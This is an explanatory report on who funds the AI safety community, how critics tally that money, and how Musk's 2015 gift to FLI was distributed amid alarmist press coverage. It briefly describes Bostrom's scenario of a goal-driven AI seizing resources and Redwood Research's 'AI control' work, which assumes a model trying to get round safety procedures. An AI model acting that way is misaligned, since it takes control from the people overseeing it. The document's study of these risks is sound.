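# Wealthy Funders, Famous Advocates and the Dispute over Alarm in AI Safety

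## Who makes up the AI safety community, and who pays for it?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, organisations, funders and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It began around 2000 with a few people writing about machines that did not yet exist. It now includes university groups, nonprofit laboratories, teams inside the AI companies, training programmes, think tanks and protest groups, which agree on little beyond the view that very capable AI could go badly wrong. Most of the groups outside the companies depend on donations, a large share of which comes from one couple's fortune.

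They worry most about existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could recover. An early summary of how AI could pose an existential risk is *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, wrote in 2015 under its old name, Open Philanthropy. It draws on *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that once engineers build a system that matches people at most intellectual work, the step to a system far beyond people could be very fast, leaving little time to find and fix mistakes. If the system is also an agent, meaning that it predicts the results of possible actions and picks the ones that score best against a goal, it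 may seek more resources, because they make almost any goal easier to reach. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then growing chunks of the universe into paperclips. The AI understands its makers perfectly well, but it pursues the goal they wrote down, which omits nearly everything they cared about.

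Coefficient Giving called this argument "highly speculative" and listed ways it could fail. Nobody knew when such systems might arrive, narrower AI might transform the world first, and the argument depended on a machine acting as an agent across many domains. On the same page, Coefficient Giving raised a separate danger, that governments or others would use AI for war, surveillance or social control, and noted that the field's early organisations had paid it less attention.

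Much of the money and many of the people in AI safety come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its followers compare causes by how much is at stake and how little others are doing about them. AI risk ranked high on both measures in the early 2010s, and Coefficient Giving took it up for those reasons. The movement also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare on the same reasoning. But many machine-learning researchers who work on safety have no interest in effective altruism.

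Some groups in the AI safety community study AI systems or the policies that might govern them. Redwood Research, for example, works on "AI control", meaning safety procedures that should hold even when a model is trying to get round them, and Epoch AI collects data on how fast the technology is moving. Other groups, known as field-builders, use grants, training, conferences and career support to create the research field and supply it with people. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), BlueDot Impact's online courses had trained over 4,500 people, and MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a pipeline of talent running into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

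Campaigners, who talk to voters and politicians, start from a weak position. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. Campaigners can respond with a broader message. The Inquirer quotes Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, on a declaration of AI policy priorities whose supporters range from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders. One of its headings is "Keeping Humans In Charge", which people can support without having a view on extinction.

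Organisations also move between these roles. FLI began by giving research grants and later moved into public and political advocacy. The field's oldest institute worked on theory for most of its history and now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

### The early donors

That institute is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It had no products to sell and no university behind it, so it depended on wealthy donors who took its ideas seriously. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave it money and some prominence in the 2000s, but years later turned against the field. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became another major donor. He stayed in the field and went on to co-found FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential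 Risk in Cambridge.

Funding was still small by later standards in 2015, when Coefficient Giving put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford at about $1 million each. An organisation of that size can lose a good part of its staff if a single donor changes their mind. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million, enough to run both institutes for about five years. The money was for regranting, in which an intermediary passes one donor's money on to many recipients of its own choosing.

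The early community was small, and so were its budgets. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, began talking to the Singularity Institute in 2011 after readers kept asking about the institute. In 2013 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky met MIRI with two scientific advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, to discuss its strategy. Karnofsky later led the foundation that became Coefficient Giving, and Amodei co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Much of what outsiders later took for coordination goes back to acquaintances like these, made when hardly anyone else was interested in AI safety.

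### The money in 2026

The funder Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Individual grants have grown along with the total. The largest, $160 million, goes to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving for alignment research (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Redwood Research is expected to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three, more than double what it received in the previous four years. Decisions have also become faster. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for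 an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wants to set up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

The funder gives two main reasons for the hurry. Its staff think transformative AI may be only a few years off, and they expect a wave of new philanthropic money that the field must be large enough to absorb. Both reasons are sensible, but when one funder is this much bigger than the rest, having fewer people approve each grant also means that fewer people decide what the field works on.

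Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The couple therefore supplied roughly four fifths of the total. About a third of the total went to AI safety. The funder's commitment to global health is at least as large. Otis Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put its support for GiveWell's recommended programmes at $4.5 billion for the three years to 2028, including $1 billion for 2026.

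The best-known alternative is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.33 million in recommended grants for 2025, about a tenth of Coefficient Giving's AI safety figure for that year. Twelve evaluators each state, for every applicant they assess, how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. Tallinn similarly states how much it is worth to defer to each evaluator. Software then works through many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

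Nine of the twelve evaluators made their names public. Two of them, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, which also received money from the fund. The fund divides its evaluators into tracks, and $1.561 million of MIRI's $1.607 million came from a track in which neither of them sat, while the other $46,000 came from their own. This separation gives some protection against conflicts of interest, but the overlap is typical of a community in which the people who judge applications and the people who write them have often known each other for years.

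The fund's recipients include many kinds of organisation. The largest sum, $2.035 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. The AI Policy Institute received $1.635 million, the biosecurity project SecureDNA $1.5 million, the RAND Corporation's technology and security centre $1.022 million and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism $783,000.

Other funders are smaller or newer. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, steered roughly $60 million towards the field in 2025, and by that measure had already passed Tallinn's fund. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, often to individuals. The founders of AI companies may eventually give far more than all of these. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports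 that Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

The older fortunes may depend on the AI industry more than they appear to. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are "pretty leveraged into AI" through their investments. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies would hit several of the field's donors at once, and adding more donors like them would protect the field less than adding donors whose wealth is independent of AI. One commenter on Chen's draft wasn't worried about this, because safety funding might matter less if AI had stalled.

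Coefficient Giving itself regards the concentration as a problem. In October 2025 it said that its own and Good Ventures' money made up a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and that other funders could correct its blind spots. It admitted, for example, that it had been slow to see that better AI was making technical safety research more productive. Its grantees have their own reasons to want other donors. A conservative policy group benefits from recognisably conservative backers, and a group working on European law benefits from European ones. Many top grantees also want to get less than half of their income from any single source.

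Such a ceiling on money from the largest funder makes smaller funders more important than their totals suggest. If an organisation will take at most half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else allows it to accept another from Good Ventures, so an outside donor's gift counts roughly double. An organisation at its ceiling that loses an outside donor likewise loses twice the amount of the gift.

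### How a total is built

Critics of the community have added up its funding, most persistently Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping its organisations and donors. Fortune (2025) reported in November that she had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried (the convicted founder of the exchange FTX). David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her work in arguing that public distrust of AI was manufactured. By October 2026 her total had reached $2.879 billion, of which about $2.034 billion, or 71%, came from Coefficient Giving.

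The $2 billion figure agrees reasonably well with Coefficient Giving's own records. The funder's annual figures for 2024 to 2026 add up to a little over $1.5 billion, which leaves a believable $500 million or so for everything before 2024 and for policy grants outside its three categories. But two thirds of the $1.5 billion is the 2026 figure, which was still a forecast in September. The rest is committed money, some of which recipients will spend over two or three years. Treating the $2 billion as money already spent would therefore badly overstate what the field has had to work with.

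Weiss-Blatt's figure for Tallinn's fund, $216 million, matches the fund's own records less well. The rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, from $2.01 million at the end of 2019 to the two rounds of 2024, total about $111 million, and the 2025 round brings the sum to $146 million. Some of the $70 million difference may well be real giving, because the fund set up a committee in 2024 to make grants without applications, and Tallinn also gives outside the fund. For some purposes even $146 million is too high, because nearly $10 million of the 2025 round consists of pledges that Tallinn will pay only if other donors also contribute, and some recipients work on biosecurity or on extending life.

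Totals like this most often go wrong by counting transfers between funders twice. The fund's total of $21.29 million for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million in grants that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised with Tallinn's money. Adding Lightspeed's grants to the fund's total would count that $9.62 million twice. Musk's $10 million could likewise be counted once as a gift to FLI and again as FLI's grants to researchers. Weiss-Blatt's total combines past grants, transfers and projections, so it is not a count of separate dollars that reached people doing the work.

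She also sets aside $868.4 million as too uncertain to include. Including it would raise the total to about $3.75 billion, and if none of it came from Coefficient Giving, the funder's share would drop from 71% to 54%. Coefficient Giving's own comparison with climate philanthropy implies a still lower share. It estimated that donors gave $9 to $15 billion to climate mitigation in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. Taken literally, that puts AI safety philanthropy at $450 to $750 million in 2024, and Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be 22% to 37% of it. The categories do not match, and "about 20 times" is a loose figure. All these calculations still put Coefficient Giving far ahead of any other funder, but they do not establish that it supplies about 70% of the money.

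A 2026 report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gives a much larger figure. It put the spending of a network around Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion, with $37.8 billion more in public pledges. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, reproduces the New York Post's account of the report and calls that account deceptive. The account itself gives reason for suspicion, since it attributes $611 million, about a tenth of the headline number, to candidates, politically active groups that hide their donors, and AI safety organisations combined. Coefficient Giving directs over $1 billion a year across all its causes, so counting everything its donors give away, including money for malaria programmes, quickly produces a total of several billion. Such a total reflects the donors' wealth and doesn't show how much they spend on AI.

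### Four things that "alarmist" runs together

Weiss-Blatt maps what she calls an "AI doom" ecosystem, and critics commonly describe its members as alarmist. Critics who use the word may be objecting to the members' claims, their tone, the remedies they propose or the speakers themselves. An argument can easily start with one of these complaints and end with another, so it helps to distinguish them.

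The truth of a claim such as "advanced AI has a one in ten chance of causing human extinction this century" does not depend on who makes it or how loudly. The relevant evidence concerns how AI systems behave and whether people can control them.

People may have good reasons to dislike vivid warnings about AI, but a calm version of the same warning makes the same claim. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely give odds of 10%, 20% or more for an AI catastrophe. Researchers had been comparing these estimates, which they call p(doom), for years before a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, set off the panic. Coefficient Giving's 2015 page is an even clearer example of a calm tone, since it discusses the end of humanity in the style of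 a grant assessment, with footnotes.

The remedy is whatever the speaker wants done. In 2015 Coefficient Giving thought a philanthropist might pay for research in computer science, law, ethics and economics. MIRI, starting from much the same fear, now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Someone can accept the claim but reject that remedy, perhaps because a rival country would carry on regardless. It is also possible to want strict rules for AI companies to protect jobs or children while thinking extinction is a fantasy. As Fortune describes it, Weiss-Blatt's map covers hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium, together with their donors. The map therefore selects groups by the remedy they favour. It helps show who pays for the campaigning but does not examine the danger itself.

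A speaker has credentials, a record and interests. A researcher whose salary depends on Coefficient Giving has a financial interest, and so does one who holds shares in an AI company, though these interests may favor opposite conclusions. Knowing a speaker's interests helps a listener decide how carefully to check their claims.

Critics can object to the speakers, their tone, their claim and their remedy in a single remark. Nathan Leamer, who heads the advocacy group Build American AI, told the New York Post, in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy, that a "huge ecosystem" was pushing "AI doomerism with zero regard for the consequences", chiefly that America would fall behind. "Ecosystem" refers to the speakers, and "doomerism" is a criticism of their tone, or perhaps of their claim. Falling behind is an objection to the remedy, and a serious one if the remedy is a halt that only one country observes.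 But even if Leamer is right about that, the odds of catastrophe are unchanged.

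## How did researchers take Elon Musk's money in 2015 while rejecting the headlines?

Most of the people who made AI risk famous in 2014 did not work in AI. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher, Stephen Hawking was a physicist, and Elon Musk ran a car company and a rocket company. By the summer of 2015 Musk's money was going to computer scientists on three continents, including one who had told a magazine in January that AI taking over was "not that big of a worry for us". FLI, which received the gift, made this possible by pointing reporters towards AI researchers and by distributing the money through the ordinary procedures of academic science, though those procedures helped the research more than they improved the headlines.

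### The warnings of 2014

Hawking wrote his first widely read warning with three co-authors. In May 2014, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Independent, that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Another co-author, the physicist Max Tegmark, was president of the newly founded FLI, which Hawking and colleagues listed among the few institutes working on the danger.

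Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same year. On 2 August Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he said, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," and mentioned the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but cannot (Fortune, 2014). Musk also wanted an international framework to regulate AI. Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Inside Philanthropy's *$10 Million Isn't Much to Fight Humanity's "Biggest Existential Threat"* later quoted that line alongside Musk's.

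Musk's image of a demon partly fits Bostrom's argument, since Bostrom thinks that engineers may overrate their ability to control what they build. But a demon is malicious, while the paperclip machine in Bostrom's book has no malice and pursues a badly written goal. Musk's image also leaves out all the conditions in the argument, so a listener could easily mistake it for a prediction.

People who built AI systems tried to talk Musk out of his alarm about AI. On 19 November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, invited him to dinner with two researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory. Yann LeCun, the laboratory's head and one of the guests, told Metz for *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) that Musk would not change his mind. A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of good AI researchers who might work on Tesla's self-driving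 cars.

LeCun's view was the usual one in the profession. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), many prominent researchers thought Bostrom's views were implausible, or a distraction from the technology's near-term benefits and moral problems. AI systems at the time could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex".

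### A closed meeting and a mild letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, and Jaan Tallinn paid for all of it. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants, among them AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers and ethicists. The organisers admitted no reporters and promised that nobody's statements would be shared outside the meeting without permission. FLI's *AI conference* (2015) explains that these rules were meant to keep the discussion candid. Eight years later, Anthony Aguirre, another of FLI's founders, told *Bloomberg Businessweek* for *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* that he remembered the mood as positive and collegial.

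The closed meeting still covered the subject that annoyed so many researchers. Bostrom gave a talk on research into the safety of superintelligence. McMillan (2015) reported in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* that Musk spoke on the Sunday about an "intelligence explosion", a sudden and uncontrolled leap in an AI's abilities. McMillan found it remarkable that someone so famous was addressing a meeting on AI ethics, a topic long left to obscure academics.

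The conference produced an open letter and a longer document of research priorities. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, wrote the first drafts of both, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. Conn (2015) writes in FLI's year-end newsletter, *2015*, that nearly everyone present had signed the letter by the end of the meeting.

The letter, preserved in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is hard to object to. The signatories say that AI is progressing steadily and that its potential benefits are huge, possibly including the end of disease and poverty. They recommend research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that the systems do what people want. They don't mention extinction, ask anyone to slow down, or call for government regulation, as Musk had in October.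 The only hint of danger is a phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls". The longer document has a section on superintelligence, alongside topics such as computer security, law and economics.

This mildness attracted people who disagreed sharply. LeCun and Etzioni signed, as did Bostrom, Musk, Hawking and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. They could all agree that research on reliable AI was worth doing, but signing committed them to little more than that. The list of names is good evidence that safety research had become respectable enough for the heads of large laboratories to endorse in public, but not that AI researchers had adopted Bostrom's view.

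### The headlines

The first news stories mischaracterized the letter. CNET and the BBC described it as a call to protect humanity from machines and to rein in AI research. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) complained that within a day the media had called the letter "apocalyptic" and a warning of a robot uprising.

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) angrily took the organisers' side. Its writer called the letter "bloodless" and accused journalists of lying about it. Neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who worked on the letter, and the writer thought such stories relied on old remarks by Musk and Hawking because these were quick to find and sure to attract readers.

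Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, told the magazine she was alarmed that coverage had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines. According to the magazine, reporters instead treated the letter as an act of contrition.

Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had attended the conference and contributed to both documents, said the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer-term problems. He worried about systems that reach a high-level goal in a way nobody anticipated, such as mortgage software that breaks privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. He thought runaway superintelligence was a subject for "a few people" to define properly, because researchers with decades in the field had learned that a method that works in principle can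 fail in practice when the number of variables outgrows the available computing power. He also doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, which now looks mistaken.

Krakovna and Selman both objected to the coverage, but for different reasons. Selman thought the danger was remote. Tegmark thought it was serious, and argued so in the same essay in which he attacked the scaremongers. He wrote that humans control tigers by being smarter, so if people give up their position as the smartest, they might also give up control. He compared a future AI's indifference to people with that of engineers who flood an anthill to build a dam. By his account, most of the AI researchers in Puerto Rico thought machines had a better than 50% chance of matching people at every mental task within the researchers' lifetimes. He objected mainly to the newspapers' tone and their pictures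 of robots with guns.

### From one gift to 37 grants

On 15 January, days after the letter came out, FLI announced that Musk was giving it $10 million. (According to Conn, he told the participants at the end of the conference.) The announcement put the researchers first. In a statement reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them. In the accompanying video, however, he talked about scenarios from which human civilization does not recover. The Popular Science writer updated the article to concede that it had "underplayed" FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was.

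The terms of the gift separated the money from Musk's opinions more than the statement did. Musk was funding a competition open to anyone in the world. Most of the money had to go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015). Applications opened on 22 January. The research priorities document, which conference attendees had already discussed, showed applicants what kind of work FLI wanted.

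Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of about $105 million. Sixteen reviewers assessed the proposals in two rounds, and a panel met in late June to decide the awards. About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the winners received less than 7% of the total requested. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, followed the process closely and wrote a long account of it, which includes no role for Musk in choosing projects.

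Musk did set some awkward financial conditions. His contribution to this first round was capped at $6 million, and FLI had to spend $2 million a year for three years. If a one-year project took $200,000 from the first year's money, the same amount would be left without a project in each of the next two years. Some of the $6 million would therefore go unspent unless every winning project ran for the full three years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which paid for more projects and made room for shorter ones, and its staff helped applicants stretch their budgets over three years. Open Philanthropy was also cautious about publicity, and noted with some concern that FLI had no public relations professional working on the grants.

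Open Philanthropy, the second funder, also brought in its own judges. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed in the first round. Ten passed that round, and four of those won grants.

FLI announced 37 awards on 1 July, but its publications give different totals for them. The press release gives about $7 million and the annual report $7.1 million, while the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, its current page on the programme, gives $6.5 million. The recommended grants listed in the annual report add up to $6.70 million, with $4.76 million for 32 research projects, $1.5 million for one research centre, and $449,000 for four conferences and educational programmes. The $7.1 million figure is close to the $7.19 million available, which combined $6 million from Musk and $1.186 million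 from Open Philanthropy. The $6.5 million may reflect awards that shrank or lapsed after FLI published the list. Headlines gave the programme's value as $10 million, but FLI planned to spend $4 million of that later, on whatever areas turned out to be promising.

### Who received the money

Thirty of the 37 awards went to people at universities or, in one case, at a Swiss AI laboratory. Several recipients held or had held high office in their profession. Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, received $200,000 for work on systems that detect when they can't handle a situation. Manuela Veloso, a former AAAI president, received $200,000 for research on machines that explain their decisions. Selman, who had publicly played down the danger Musk feared most, received $24,950.

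The largest award, though, was $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom. MIRI received another $299,000 in two grants. Together they took 27% of the recommended money, so a good part of it went to the people whose ideas had first alarmed Musk. He would probably have chosen to fund them first even without a competition, so the competition mainly affected who received the other 73%.

Expert review also gave only limited protection against conflicts of interest. The two largest project grants, $342,727 and $275,000, went to Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi, who both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. Both were obvious candidates on merit. Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and Russell's project became one of the best-known early attempts to have machines learn what people value. Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, worked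 at Bostrom's institute. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses further ties on the funder's side. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy, five had links to Bostrom's institute, and MIRI's director shared a house with two of GiveWell's analysts. The procedure kept Musk's slogans out of the choice of projects, but the community was too small to keep the people awarding grants well separated from those applying for them.

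Open Philanthropy, which had helped pay for the awards, was pleased with them in 2015 but somewhat less enthusiastic a year and a half later. In its follow-up, it reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Its programme officer thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising enough to have funded directly. But Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some academics were applying the label "safety research" to work they would have done anyway.

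This is the weakness of attracting established scientists with an open call, and the small grants made it worse. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, perhaps for this reason. Few of the winning projects involved deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems.

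### Pointing away from the celebrities

Throughout 2015 FLI's staff tried to turn attention from Musk and Hawking to people who worked in AI. In May Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, remarked on the media's relentless interest in public figures and directed readers to a survey of researchers' opinions by the blogger Scott Alexander. She wrote that AI researchers agree that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". Her summary fairly described the common ground, as the open letter shows, but it was weaker evidence of what the profession believed, because Alexander had chosen eminent researchers who had already made strong statements of concern.

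The July announcement followed the same plan. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quoted three winners, Veloso, Rossi and Dietterich, and gave the most space to Dietterich's explanation of his project. Tegmark used the opening of a *Terminator* film that week to say that the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

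Reporters took this in unevenly. In January, Engadget had referred to the same films in its headline about the gift, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015). A July report preserved by the Oxford Martin School was headlined *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, although its text described the projects soberly enough. Fortune (2015), by contrast, told its readers that the disasters in question were not the usual Hollywood ones. In January, CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* had reported the open letter and quoted its mildest sentence. By its follow-up, Open Philanthropy had the impression that popular articles were becoming more accurate and more sympathetic, though it could not tell how much the grants had helped.

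### What Musk's fame added

The most obvious contribution was money on a scale the field had not seen. Open Philanthropy and Musk were the only funders of the competition, which Open Philanthropy described as the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

His fame also brought signatures. On 11 January the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted just over 70. The number soon passed 1,000, then 5,000, and reached about 8,600 by the end of the year. A comment in an online discussion among supporters that January attributed most of the early growth to a tweet by Musk. The timing makes this plausible, but the letter was widely covered in the news that week, and nobody appears to have separated the tweet's effect from that of the coverage.

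The first 70 people to sign the letter, before the rush, included Russell, Dietterich, Peter Norvig of Google, the research director of Microsoft, and all three founders of DeepMind. Their names made the letter credible to other scientists, and Russell and his colleagues could gather them at a private conference without help from Twitter. The thousands who signed later made it a news story. When AAAI printed the letter in its magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor noted that nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many of the society's elected Fellows.

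The letter had at least one practical result, probably due more to the scientists who signed it than to Musk. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell then persuaded the foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy's staff came to think that academics like Russell had more influence over government research funding than the staff had assumed.

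### What it cost, and who was to blame

The main drawback of Musk's support was that his public warnings irritated researchers. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence* (2017) collected the replies. Subbarao Kambhampati, by then head of AAAI, said that "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting public debate with far-fetched takeover scenarios, and noted that a White House report on AI the year before had raised no such worry. François Chollet of Google wrote that AI made a few existing threats worse and that it was unclear whether it created new ones. In response to the suggestion that Musk had seen things others had not, Chollet's colleague David Ha said that he too had access to the most advanced AI and was "not impressed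 at all by it". Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington tweeted only a sigh. Later that month Zuckerberg called warnings like Musk's "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

Several of these replies were about Musk, but the disagreement wasn't only about him. Grace (2017), whose project AI Impacts was one of the 37 grantees, asked machine-learning researchers to what extent people's concerns about future AI rested on misunderstandings of the research. Most of the 118 who answered said to a large extent. Many of those who explained their answers wrote that current systems could do only narrow, well-specified tasks and that nobody knew how to build general AI. Grace pointed out that "people's concerns" could cover both Russell's technical worries and newspaper stories about killer robots, so the answers don't show which of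 the two the researchers were rejecting. She also suspected that they assumed anyone worried about AI expected it soon.

That last point was central to the worried side's reply. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, argues that a danger can deserve work long before the technology exists. The essay cites Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The example proves only that experts can be wrong about what is possible, and they can be wrong in either direction. But it is a fair answer to anyone who treats the absence of a known path to general AI as a reason to do no safety research.

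There is little sign that Musk's style did lasting damage to the research programme. LeCun, Etzioni and Musk all attended FLI's next big conference, in California in January 2017. By 2018 Metz thought the scientists who mocked Musk were moving towards Musk's view, since DeepMind and OpenAI (the laboratory Musk had helped to found in 2015) both had safety teams. Selman, who had been relaxed three years earlier, told Metz that the new systems were very powerful and that "we cannot understand their impact". Etzioni had not changed his mind, and told an audience that year that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

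Tegmark and Popular Science blamed the press for the distortion, and for the first week's headlines they had a good case. The letter contained no apocalyptic warning, and the sober reports in CIO and Fortune show that journalists could get the story right. Still, the organisers had made the wrong version easy to write. They shut reporters out of the conference and would not release a full list of attendees, so a journalist on a deadline had a dull document and two very quotable celebrities. Hawking was on FLI's advisory board, and Tegmark had signed Hawking's warning only eight months before.

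Blaming the press is even harder in 2017. In the week of the open letter, reporters had attributed Musk's fears to the letter, which did not contain them. But Musk himself said the line that provoked Kambhampati, in a speech to elected officials with the power to regulate.

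## Why did the largest foundation favour quiet technical work, and how do donors shape what is said?

A year before Elon Musk warned the US governors about AI, Holden Karnofsky explained why a donor who took the danger seriously should be wary of such speeches. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and announced in a 2016 essay that the risks of advanced AI would get more of his senior staff's time that year than any other cause. He put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years. The foundation would fund research and the training of researchers, and it would be careful about publicity.

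### From headlines to hostile researchers

Karnofsky thought that people trying to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to crude and inaccurate stories in the press. He argued that such stories could lead governments to regulate too early. He believed that the AI systems of 2016 did a lot of good and posed few risks, so new rules would mostly slow useful products or push research underground or abroad. AI researchers who opposed those rules might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks, however careful. That would have damaged his plan, because he wanted leading AI researchers to do much of the safety work.

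Karnofsky worried that if he paid people to think about how terrorists or dictators might misuse AI, he would unintentionally give them a reason to attract as much attention as possible to their subject. He also thought he could lose researchers' respect, even without headlines, by promoting lines of research that leading people in the field had not examined and did not believe in.

He was open to some public discussion. He thought exaggerated coverage had already made premature regulation a real possibility, and he was interested in funding institutions that would publicly analyse whether and when governments should intervene, even if for the foreseeable future they only argued against it.

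Karnofsky supported his claims about the press and governments mostly with his own judgement, but he had better evidence about researchers. His staff asked for 35 confidential conversations, making a special effort to reach sceptics and people they did not know well, and held 25. About three quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students or junior researchers.

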